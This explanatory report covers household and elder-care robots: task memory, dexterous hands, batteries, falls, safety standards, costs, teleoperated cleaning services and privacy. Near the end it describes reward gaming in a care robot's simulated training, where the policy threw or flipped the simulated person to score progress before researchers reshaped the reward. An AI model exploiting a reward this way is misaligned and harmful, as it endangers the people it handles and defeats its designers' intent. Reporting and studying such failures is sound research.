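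Larchenko and colleagues deal with this by having the model track which stage of the chore it has reached. It estimates the stage from the images, takes a vote over successive estimates to smooth out mistakes, and uses the result to help determine the next movement. In 2025 the team cut each demonstration into equal slices of time, but found that on average only half of the moments in a slice belonged to the step that was supposed to define it, partly because people work at different speeds. In 2026 they replaced 1,093 time slices with 413 stages based on what the demonstrator was doing. The method works for chores that somebody has demonstrated and labelled in advance, but a family's own request, such as "put the winter clothes in the loft and bring down the summer ones", has no such list of stages.

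Three of the ten tasks in VLA-REPLICA require counting, another simple kind of memory. In one, the robot trains on shaking pepper onto a plate one, two or three times, and then has to shake it four or five times. It can't tell much by looking at the plate, so it has to remember how many times it has already shaken the pepper.

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models plan long household tasks from free-form instructions, with less emphasis on the movements. The best models reached 59% of the individual goals but completed only 16% of the tasks. The tests used GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, which newer models have overtaken, so the scores would probably be higher today. Performance improved substantially with a spatial memory of where things were, an episodic memory of earlier attempts, and a separate critic that reviewed progress. HomeBody's simulated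 copy of the kitchen serves a similar purpose to the spatial memory.

A robot also has to change its plan when the home changes. Over an hour, someone might take the clean mug it was about to put away, or add a dirty plate to a rack it has already checked. BEHAVIOR's demonstrators sorted items in whatever order they liked, so Larchenko and colleagues had to create special stages without a fixed order. Interruptions by other people are less predictable than the order a demonstrator chooses.

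Cooking combines all of these difficulties. The robot must remember what is already in the pot and adjust when the pan is too hot, and any early mistake affects the rest of the recipe. Rivière and Denain found that by February 2026 robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad.

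## What can robot hands and bodies not yet do?

A robot that remembered every step of a long chore would still need hands that can do the work and a body that can run long enough to finish it. The best robot hands now have about as many joints as human ones, but they sense much less by touch, and most are either weak or fragile. Humanoid robots run for a few hours on a charge. Some overheat within minutes, and humanoids with legs fall over when they lose power.

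### Joints, strength and wear

Most working robots have no fingers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks wrote that the dominant robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the other common type. He wrote that nobody had built jointed fingers that were strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. A gripper can hold a spray bottle by the neck, but it can't also pull the trigger.

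More than ten companies now sell hands with several jointed fingers, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025). The table compares some recent designs with the human hand. The figures for NEO, a humanoid for homes, come from its maker, 1X, in *NEO’s Hands* (2026). Those for Atlas, which Boston Dynamics builds for factories, come from Губайловский's *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*.

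| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Human | More than 20 | Forearm muscles pull tendons; about 17,000 touch receptors |
| NEO | 25, including 3 in the wrist | Forearm motors pull tendons; touch sensors in the skin |
| SharpaWave | 22 | Motors drive all 22 independently |
| Apex Hand | 21 | 16 move independently; touch sensors on fingers and palm |
| ByteDexter V1 | 20 | 15 move independently; rigid links instead of tendons |
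| Atlas (October 2026) | 13 | Three fingers and a thumb, for mass production |

The number of joints has become a poor guide to what a hand can do. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that low-cost hands now routinely manage all 33 grips in a standard classification. It recommends comparing hands by fingertip force, the thumb's reach across the palm, and durability. One open design with 16 degrees of freedom manages every grip, but its peak fingertip force averages only 2.14 newtons, about the weight of a 220-gram apple.

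Soapy water makes a glass harder to hold because it reduces friction. To hold a glass of weight W between a thumb and one finger, each must press with a force of at least W / 2μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram glass weighs 2.9 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each fingertip must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If soapy water halves μ, each must press with at least 5.9 newtons. 1X says NEO's fingertips can exert up to 45 newtons.

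Engineers often have to give up strength to gain dexterity, as *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) found in its comparison of human and robot hands. Even the most advanced robot hands lack the flexibility and softness of human joints and flesh. Part of the difficulty is that motors must be small to fit inside the palm, while larger ones in the forearm need tendons that run through the wrist. The *GR-Dexter Technical Report* judges that rigid links can make a hand more durable and easier to maintain than tendons do.

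Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist Meet Karl* explains that a human-like hand is hard to build partly because it must also stay in one piece when the robot bangs it on a table or falls. The company's engineers left the little finger off the new Atlas hand to make it simpler and more reliable. *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* (김, 2026) reports that the hand is about the size of a person's and can drill holes in wood and tighten nuts with its fingertips.

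Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Dave Lee, 2026) quotes the magazine's judgment that hands with everything packed into a human shape are fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations. The survey predicts that factories will use hands with 6 to 12 degrees of freedom and general-purpose humanoids will use hands with 20 to 22. If so, home robots would get the kind of hand that is hardest to make durable.

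Speed is less of a problem for the hardware. The repair website iFixit lists a top speed of 8 metres a second for NEO's hands, far faster than people move when putting plates away.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argues that humanoids trained on video of people will not become dexterous, however much video their makers collect. Optimists point out that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first used knowledge of how people hear, see and write to put the data into a suitable form. Speech recognisers usually receive sound that software has already split into frequency bands, a method from telephone engineering. Image networks have a structure partly modelled on the visual cortex, which helps them recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text as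 tokens.

Engineers could do this because people had long had ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and words. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so Brooks thinks nobody yet knows which touch data to collect or how to prepare it.

His evidence that touch matters includes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Each fingertip normally has about 1,000 touch receptors, and some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

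Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing, because their policies react to the present moment while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use might improve markedly but would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He forecasts in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that dexterous hands will not be generally available before 2030. Brooks has a stake in the argument, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather back humanoids.

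One reader who objected to Brooks's 2025 essay cited Kim Stenger, a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch cannot reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. Another reader recalled that sceptics had once expected language models to fail because they learned words without experiencing the things the words refer to, but conceded that there is no comparable store of data for hands.

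The match test shows that touch makes a person faster and surer, but it doesn't show that a robot could never learn the task by sight. The woman did eventually light the match, even though she had no time to adapt to numb fingertips. Some chores also need little touch. Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes with approval, observes that folding towels takes little force, tolerates errors of one to three centimetres, and keeps the grip visible. Brooks's argument is stronger for doing up a button, handling a wet glass or finding something at the back of a full cupboard.

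### Hands that measure force

When 1X introduced NEO's new hands in July 2026, it claimed that hardware no longer limited what humanoids can do and that only data did. Small electric motors spin fast but with little force, so engineers usually gear them down, often by 100 or 200 to one. A push on the fingertip then reaches the motor at a hundredth of its strength or less, and friction in the gears hides it. 1X gears its motors down by only about 5 to 15 to one, so the finger gives way when something pushes it, and the hand's electronics can measure how hard the push was.

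Sensors in the skin also measure pressure, the point of contact and shear, which is the sideways pull on the fingertip. A grip starts to slip when the shear exceeds the friction coefficient μ times the pressure, so a robot that detects rising shear can tighten its grip before it drops the glass. Brooks had written in reply to a reader that some of the sensing has to happen at the point of contact and not only in the motors, and the skin sensors meet that requirement.

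All the performance figures come from 1X, including positioning to within 0.2 millimetres, millions of test cycles for the fingers and more than two million for the wrist. humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* (2026) independently reviews the specification but doesn't test the hands. 1X also published clips of NEO picking up coins, zipping a jacket and plugging in a charger. In its text, 1X gives no success rates for these tasks and doesn't say whether a person was controlling the hands.

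Even if the figures are right, they address only the hardware half of Brooks's argument. A robot with touch sensors still needs examples of how to use their readings. 1X expects NEO to collect these examples itself, since it records the forces in every grasp, but this plan has the same chicken-and-egg problem as other plans to collect data from home robots.

Researchers are also trying to record touch while people work. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT fixed a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's, whose touch sensors record each contact, and the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks considers this a step beyond video, but far from capturing everything a person feels. Researchers could directly test how much touch adds by running a policy that already uses fingertip sensors, such as Figure's Helix 02,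 with the sensors on and off, on tasks where the fingers are out of sight.

### Batteries, heat and wear

iFixit lists an 842-watt-hour battery and a four-hour running time for NEO, which implies an average draw of about 210 watts. Atlas also runs for about four hours and can swap its own batteries in under three minutes, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Both running times are makers' figures. In January, Brooks put the battery life of humanoids in minutes, not hours.

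Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, counts short running time as a serious problem in factories, where shifts last 8 to 12 hours. It matters less in a home. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would need nearly five hours and one recharge to do the average American's 73 minutes of daily chores. NEO's listed fast-charging time is six minutes for each hour of running. Doubling its battery would add about 4 kilograms to the 30-kilogram robot, at roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

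Heat can stop a robot long before its battery runs out. A motor's force is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the force quadruples the heat. A robot crouching in front of a dishwasher heats its knee motors even while it stays still.

In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies its operator's whole-body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks with crouching, and the robot collapsed if run too long. According to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a year or two ago Unitree's G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes, then needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest. Understanding AI, which reports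 both cases, is unsure whether the problem is general, because Unitree builds its robots to be cheap and may use poorer components.

Other faults appear only after long use, so a short demonstration doesn't reveal them. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, found that a few robots that had been working for a while fell over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching began to disconnect a cable. Straightening the leg reconnected it.

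More joints also mean more parts that can break. iFixit lists 75 degrees of freedom for NEO, 44 of them in its hands. If each joint failed on average once in ten years, the robot would need a repair about every seven weeks. 1X reports two million wrist cycles, which a household robot could reach in about a year and a half. That assumes four hours of work a day, one wrist bend per action, and the 15 actions a minute that Figure's robot averaged in its dishwasher run.

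Simpler robots can last much longer. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics made Sawyer, a robot arm without legs or humanlike hands. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory ran for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, before it shut down in late 2025.

### When a robot falls

A standing humanoid, like a broom balanced on a palm, falls over unless something keeps correcting its lean. If the motors stop doing this in a rigid body as tall as Atlas (1.9 metres), a small lean roughly triples every 0.4 seconds. The robot would hit the floor within a couple of seconds, or sooner if its knees also fold.

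The energy of the fall is mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and h is the height its centre of mass falls. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives a weight of 90 kilograms. Assume that the centre of mass is halfway up and ends near the floor:

Atlas: 90 × 9.8 × 0.95 ≈ 840 joules

NEO (30 kilograms, 1.68 metres): 30 × 9.8 × 0.84 ≈ 250 joules

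A falling Atlas would land with as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from about 8.6 metres. For NEO, the equivalent drop is about 2.5 metres. Nearly all of this difference comes from the robots' masses, because their heads would hit the floor at similar speeds, about 7.5 and 7 metres a second, if both toppled like rigid poles.

Larger robots fall with much more energy because mass grows with the cube of length. A robot with every dimension doubled would weigh eight times as much and its centre of mass would fall twice as far, so the fall would release 16 times the energy. Small humanoids that seem harmless are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous full-size ones are.

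Brooks also warns about the motors in current humanoids, which quickly pump energy into the legs to recover from a stumble. If the recovery fails, the legs can swing with that energy and hit whatever is in the way. Brooks was once far too close to a Digit when it fell, and advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

1X made NEO light and gave it a soft covering, which lengthens the distance over which a blow comes to a stop. Doubling that distance halves the average force. iFixit lists NEO as scoring below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, which car-crash engineers calculate from how sharply a blow accelerates the head. That score is less reassuring if it comes from a swinging arm than from a falling robot, because the arm carries far less energy. 1X told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children could not join its home trials.

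Brooks objects that light robots are too weak to carry much or to steady an elderly person. Wheels partly avoid the trade-off between weight and safety, because a wheeled robot stays upright when the power fails, so it can be heavier and stronger. But without legs, it could work on only one floor in many houses.

### What the safety rules cover

Industrial robots normally have a red button that cuts the power to their motors. On a balancing robot, cutting the power could cause a fall. Rethink Robotics had a milder version of this problem, because its robot arms might drop onto someone underneath when they lost power. Its engineers designed a circuit that turned the unpowered motors into brakes. Brooks thinks something similar might work for legs but still has to be invented.

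ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal-care robots, dates from 2014. It covers robots that fetch things and do chores, robots that help people move, and robots that carry people. In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance actively, but that standard is for industrial sites, so it would not settle what a legged robot may do in a home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

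A new Machinery Regulation is due to apply in the European Union from January 20, 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machines that rely on self-evolving, machine-learned systems for their safety functions. Robots that touch patients may also be subject to medical device rules.

Several newer standards measure how well robots perform. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) reports that Chinese experts led the first international standard for legged robots, which tests walking on stairs, on slopes and around obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. They also call for a success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps rigid objects and 85% for fragile or soft ones. E Lei, who led the standards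 work at a Beijing humanoid centre that helped draft them, calls these figures minimums. At a 90% success rate, a robot would pick up 30 dishes without a miss about 4% of the time.

A slow robot can still fall, and a learned policy can still do something its makers never saw in testing. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness, a guarantee that a VLA's movements stay within bounds when its inputs change, as an open problem. Makers can partly work around this by adding a separate system that slows or stops the robot when someone comes near. Agility, which keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people, plans to add one. But a legged robot still has to balance after it stops, so even then its safety depends on working motors, sensors and software.

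In a comment on Brooks's essay in September 2025, an Agility representative called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks replied, "Please don't hold your breath". He expects that walking humanoids won't be approved for use among people until someone invents a much safer kind of leg. Even on Agility's timeline, the robots would work around trained factory workers before they entered homes with small children.

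### What a humanoid costs to build

Blake puts the manufacturing cost of an industrial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. That range is too wide to be very useful, and it probably covers very different machines. NEO sells for $20,000, which is below the range, so 1X either builds a lighter robot for less or loses money on early sales. If Brooks is right that better engineering could cut prices fourfold at most, the cheapest machines in Blake's range would still cost about $7,500 to make. Understanding AI reports that the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting a robot to work.

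Hands are one limit on how many humanoids companies can build. By July 2026, 1X had made hundreds of its new hands and claimed it could make 10,000 that year, enough for 5,000 robots. That is about 70% of the number of full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025. 1X makes the motors, tendons, skin and touch sensors itself, so it controls their supply but has to expand production of each part to make more hands.

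Motors are another limit because most need powerful magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China dominates the supply. On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected production of the Optimus robot. If NEO used one motor for each of its 75 degrees of freedom, 5,000 robots would need 375,000 motors.

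## What do the robots now entering homes do, and who controls them?

Small numbers of humanoid robots have begun to do housework for paying customers, usually with a person steering them remotely for at least part of the job. The table shows four machines, each at the latest stage for which there is firm information.

| Robot | Price | Stage reached | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X, United States) | $20,000, or $499 a month | In production; first robots went to 1X's own staff (April 2026) | Its own software for simple tasks, a remote 1X employee for harder ones |
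| Tau Robotics' cleaners (United States) | About $30 per robot per hour | About 200 cleanings (November 2026) | A remote operator for each robot, with help from AI |
| SeeLight S1 (GigaAI, China) | Free during the trial | Shown in a model flat; trial in 100 homes planned (June 2026) | Its own software, according to GigaAI |
| Nori A3 (United States) | $1,688 | Second batch of 100 planned (August 2026) | Software that the owner can train |

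### How many humanoids are in homes?

Estimates of the number of humanoids in the world vary, partly because some count only full-size ones, which had sales of about 7,000 in 2025. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports shipments of roughly 13,000 humanoids of all kinds that year, most of them Chinese. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings such as factories and warehouses.

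However, Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October that customers had installed an estimated 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and most of the rest had been bought for entertainment. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), which reports this estimate, gives some support for it by noting that Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in humanoids, earned only $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

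On either estimate, few humanoids are in homes. Barclays' figures leave about 1,500 for everything outside industry, including shows and research.

### NEO

1X opened orders for NEO, its household humanoid robot, on October 28, 2025. According to Oitzman (2025) in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, buyers could pay a $200 deposit towards the $20,000 price, which included priority delivery in 2026, or rent the robot for $499 a month for at least six months. 1X planned to start mainly in the United States and expand to other countries from 2027.

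1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day. Owners could also schedule chores for it, such as folding laundry or tidying shelves. If NEO did not know how to do a chore, the owner could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, and the robot would learn from the session.

At launch, NEO relied mainly on remote control by a person. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test. A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset had to control it while it vacuumed and cleaned a bathroom.

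Customers booked 10,000 robots in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). At $200 each, the deposits would total about $2 million, or 1% of the robots' full price, so the bookings are better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay that price.

By April 30, 2026, so many customers were asking where their robots were that 1X published an answer, saying some would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. The company had started production in Hayward, California, but the first robots were going to its employees, who test them at home. It had made 17,000 motors there, enough for about 225 robots if each uses one motor per degree of freedom.

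It is unclear whether any paying customer had received a NEO by early December. Many of the 10,000 would have had to wait anyway. The company said it could build up to 10,000 robots a year, so even at full speed from May it could have built only about 6,700 by the end of 2026.

### Cleaning by the hour in San Francisco

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells its robots' time instead of selling robots that can't yet work alone. It began cleaning homes in late July 2026 at $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 invited households. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reports that Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes after about a month. By December, customers could book visits of one to three hours, usually with two robots, and the service had spread to Los Angeles, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots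 for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026).

The robots vacuum, wipe counters, take out rubbish and clear light clutter. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, they won't work on ladders or outdoors, or handle biohazards, medication or cash. An adult has to stay home for the whole visit, so the service is still far from unattended daily use.

A remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through each robot's cameras and decides when to let the AI work alone. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told ABC News (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026) that today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid. He told CBS News that the robot couldn't climb stairs by itself and that people mostly chose where it vacuumed. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said that it could vacuum and mop without human help. These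 accounts may differ because the robot improved in between, or because it can push a vacuum cleaner by itself once a person has chosen the room.

Other chores depend entirely on the operator. Sensors record the operator's movements, and the robot copies them in the customer's home to make a bed or fold laundry.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes what happened when a reporter for the magazine booked a cleaning without first mentioning being a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment, and Tau did not charge for the visit. A second visit went better. The robot cleaned thoroughly, but it was slow, left taps dripping and knocked things over.

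Those mistakes matter because a person was guiding the robot. The operator would have known to turn off a tap, so the cause is more likely to be the camera view, the 3D-printed claws or the missing sense of touch, and better AI alone would not fix these. Tau also trains its AI to imitate its operators at first, so the AI may learn some of their clumsiness.

Tau had completed about 200 cleanings by early November, averaging about 14 a week. Koch wants 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027, about 70 times as many.

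At least one competitor claims that its robot works without an operator. The start-up Gatsby cleaned an apartment in San Francisco in May 2026 for a customer picked at random from its waiting list, according to its founder, Frishberg (2026). The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that the company described the cleaning as fully autonomous and charged $150 a visit. If the cleaning was fully autonomous, Gatsby did in May what Koch considered impossible in July. But the claim comes from the company itself, and one apartment is too few to show how often the robot would succeed.

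### A trial in China and a cheap robot to train

The Chinese company GigaAI announced that its robot, the SeeLight S1, does whole sequences of chores without a remote operator. In a model flat in Wuhan, the wheeled robot took bread from a counter, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. A second robot took clothes from a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the robots had spent less than a month learning these chores on site. Because they had practised in the same rooms, the breakfast was a laboratory demonstration.

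GigaAI planned to lend 100 robots to ordinary households free of charge from the third quarter of 2026. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people had written to the company, many of them hoping to take part. Messages came from a woman looking after two children and her elderly parents, and from a couple, both 75, who struggled to cook and clean. The company intended to choose many kinds of household. This would make the trial a much better test than the model flat, if GigaAI publishes how many chores the robots finish and how often its staff have to help.

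Early users of robot housekeeping services in China have found them disappointingly slow. Shen and Du cite reports, which do not identify the robots, that tidying four books took more than five minutes and folding one garment took more than ten. Some robots spilled water when they reached for a mug.

GigaAI's own survey found that people would accept a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $7,400 to $14,800. The Nori A3 already costs much less, at a twelfth of NEO's price. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes it as a robot that users can customise and teach to do tasks. Because owners have to teach it, it looks better suited to hobbyists and developers than to a family that wants the laundry done.

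### What the operator sees, and what the company keeps

Tau's robots record continuously from cameras on the head and wrists, and their depth sensors map the rooms and the objects in them. Min reports that Tau's privacy policy lets the company train its AI on the recordings and keep them indefinitely unless the customer asks for their deletion. The microphones are off, and Tau says it doesn't sell personal information or use the footage for targeted advertising.

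Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, warned CBS News that the cameras could film private things such as receipts and bills. Koch replied that Tau built its own camera system, network and computers and fully controls the data. That may reduce the risk of a leak through a supplier, but it doesn't limit what Tau itself can do with the recordings.

1X lets NEO's owners mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and its software can blur people's faces. But blurring faces does not hide a bank statement on the kitchen table, and a robot in the hall can still see through an open bedroom door. GigaAI promises to collect data only with users' informed consent and to use it only for research and improving the product. All three companies need recordings from real homes to improve their robots, so they have a strong reason to persuade customers to share as much as possible.

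Remote operation may also lead customers to think a robot has automated the mopping when someone elsewhere, wearing a headset, is doing much of the work. Weinzierl argues that few people want to be cleaners, because the job has high turnover and a risk of injury. Steering a robot should be easier on the knees and back. But Tau uses the operators' work to train the AI that is meant to replace them, and Koch expects to phase them out around 2028 or 2029.

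In the meantime, the operators are also responsible for safety. They watch for people and robots getting too close to each other, and can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor, which prevents a fall as long as the motors still work.

### What an hour of robot housework costs

A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed needs four hours to do an hour's worth of housework. The cost C of one useful hour, meaning the work a person would do in an hour, is

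C = (F ÷ H + f × w) ÷ s

where F is the monthly fee, H the hours the robot works each month, f the share of that time in which an operator steers it, w the cost of the operator per hour, and s the robot's speed relative to a person's.

If a family rents NEO for $499 a month and it works three hours a day, or 90 hours a month, each hour of its work costs $5.54. The table assumes that an operator costs $20 an hour. It covers the speeds that Physical Intelligence's robots reached on most of Holson's challenges, and a more optimistic case.

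| Robot's speed | No operator | Operator a quarter of the time | Operator all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a person's | $11 | $21 | $51 |
| A quarter | $22 | $42 | $102 |
| A tenth | $55 | $105 | $255 |

If a human cleaner charges $40 an hour, a robot working at a quarter of the cleaner's speed is cheaper only if an operator steers it less than about 22% of the time. The calculation includes the operator's wage even if the company pays it, because no company can absorb that cost forever. It also assumes that the robot finishes every chore it starts. If it finished only 56% of them, as in Figure's test, and the rest were worth nothing, the cost without an operator would rise from $22 to $40, the cleaner's rate.

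A rented robot costs much less per useful hour if it works longer each day. At eight hours a day with no operator, a useful hour would cost about $8, and the robot would do 60 useful hours a month. The average American spends about 37 hours a month on cooking, cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up, so a large family could use all 60 hours, but someone living alone could not.

Low wages would reduce the cost of human operators, as better AI would. An operator who cost $5 an hour and steered all the time would add the same amount to the bill as one who cost $20 an hour and steered a quarter of the time. Companies therefore have a reason to hire operators in low-wage countries, and those that do have less reason to hurry towards full autonomy.

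Tau's customers get less for their money than the hourly price suggests. By November, a weekly visit with two robots cost $60 and a one-time visit cost $100. If a weekly visit lasts an hour and each robot works at a quarter of a person's speed, the two robots together do as much cleaning as a person does in half an hour. The customer is then paying $120 for each hour of work a person would do. If the robots worked at half a person's speed, that figure would be $60.

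Tau probably does not make money on these visits either. If it paid the operator $20 of the $30 it takes in per robot-hour, it would have $10 left for the van, the staff who travel with it, repairs and the $50,000 robot. Even if all $10 went towards the robot, paying for it would take 5,000 hours. The recordings may be worth more than the cleaning, since teleoperated data is expensive to collect and Tau's customers pay part of that cost.

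The Gadgeteer points out that a service like Tau's can grow only as fast as it adds people. If one operator could look after four robots, the wage cost would fall to $5 per robot-hour, but each robot would have to work alone about three-quarters of the time.

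## Can robots help care for old and disabled people?

Robots can already help some disabled people eat. In laboratories they have also pulled sleeves over arms, washed limbs and lifted a light mannequin into a wheelchair. Nobody has yet shown a robot moving a frail adult from bed to chair without a caregiver's help. Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, but its care homes mostly buy sensors.

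### From bed to chair

People are harder for robots to handle than plates, partly because people move. Stanford notes that even feeding someone is hard for a robot, because it struggles to adjust to small head movements.

Moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair is much harder. People who can't walk need the move to prevent pressure sores, and *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the most physically hazardous tasks for care staff. Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026).

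A caregiver first asks for permission. The person may be half asleep or in pain, and someone with dementia may agree and then forget the question. The person can also change their mind halfway through, so a robot would have to recognize a wince or a hand gripping the bed rail, as well as the word "stop".

The caregiver then rolls the person onto one side and swings their legs over the edge of the bed. An old person's skin can tear when it drags against a sheet. If a stroke has left an arm stiff, a robot that responds to resistance by pushing harder, as it might with a stuck drawer, could injure the shoulder. Sitting up can lower blood pressure, so a good caregiver waits to see whether the person feels faint.

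The robot then has to support the person's weight. Someone who can stand a little carries part of it, but their knees may give way. If they can't stand, the robot has to carry all of it, and the force presses on their skin. A 50-kilogram person weighs about 490 newtons. If two robot forearms each support a patch of body 30 centimetres by 8, the average pressure is about 77 millimetres of mercury. The textbook figure for the pressure that starts to close the smallest blood vessels in skin is 32 millimetres. Skin tolerates more than that for a few minutes but not for an hour, which is a danger if the robot gets stuck while holding someone.

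The load also shifts the robot's balance. If a 150-kilogram robot holds a 50-kilogram person half a metre in front of its own centre of mass, their combined centre of mass is 12.5 centimetres in front of the robot's own, and the person can shift it again by reaching for the chair. The robot then has to lower the person so that their hips reach the back of the seat and no arm gets trapped, without tipping the wheelchair.

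A robot that runs into a problem while unloading a dishwasher can put the plate down and wait for help, but a robot lifting a person out of bed can't safely stop halfway. Freezing leaves the person hanging, cutting the power may drop them, and returning them to bed is as difficult as finishing the move.

### Machines that lift

Japanese laboratories have worked on robots that lift patients for twenty years. The research institute RIKEN built RI-MAN and then RIBA, which had a bear's face to put patients at ease. Its successor, RIBA-II, entered Guinness World Records in 2011 as the first robot prototype able to lift a patient from a bed or wheelchair. In 2015 RIKEN presented Robear, a 140-kilogram robot from the same family, but it never went on sale. Miller and colleagues point out that the Japanese humanoids of this period followed preset movements, and that a caregiver did key parts of the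 job, such as lifting the patient's legs.

AIREC, from Waseda University in Tokyo, is the current Japanese attempt at a care robot. It moves on wheels, weighs 150 kilograms and has 35 degrees of freedom. *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (Star-Advertiser, March 2025) described it rolling a man onto his side, which caregivers do to change diapers and prevent bedsores. In November 2026, Miller and colleagues reported that it had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help, which they believe is a first for a humanoid.

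They trained AIREC's policy by trial and error in simulation, in 2,048 virtual rooms at once. A conventional reward grows as the person gets closer to the chair, but it doesn't specify how the robot should move them. In five training runs with this reward and a distant wheelchair, the simulated robot carried the person upside down by the ankles in one, launched them into the air in two, flipped them over in a fourth and succeeded only in the fifth.

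Miller and colleagues made three changes. They rewarded the robot for bringing chosen points on its arms, hands and chest close to chosen points on the person, such as the left shoulder and thigh. They sketched a rough path through the air for the person to follow. And they multiplied the reward for progress along that path by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

Here d is the largest distance between the robot's hands and lower arms and the parts of the body they should support, d₀ is 30 centimetres, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. If k were 5 centimetres, the robot would earn 95% of the reward at a distance of 15 centimetres, half at 30, and 5% at 45, so it no longer gained by throwing the person. With all three changes, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

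The simulation also shoved the person's chest at random with 300 to 500 newtons to imitate spasms. In response, the robot learned a tighter hold, with one hand over the person's shoulder. A single policy worked for simulated people weighing 11 to 33 kilograms.

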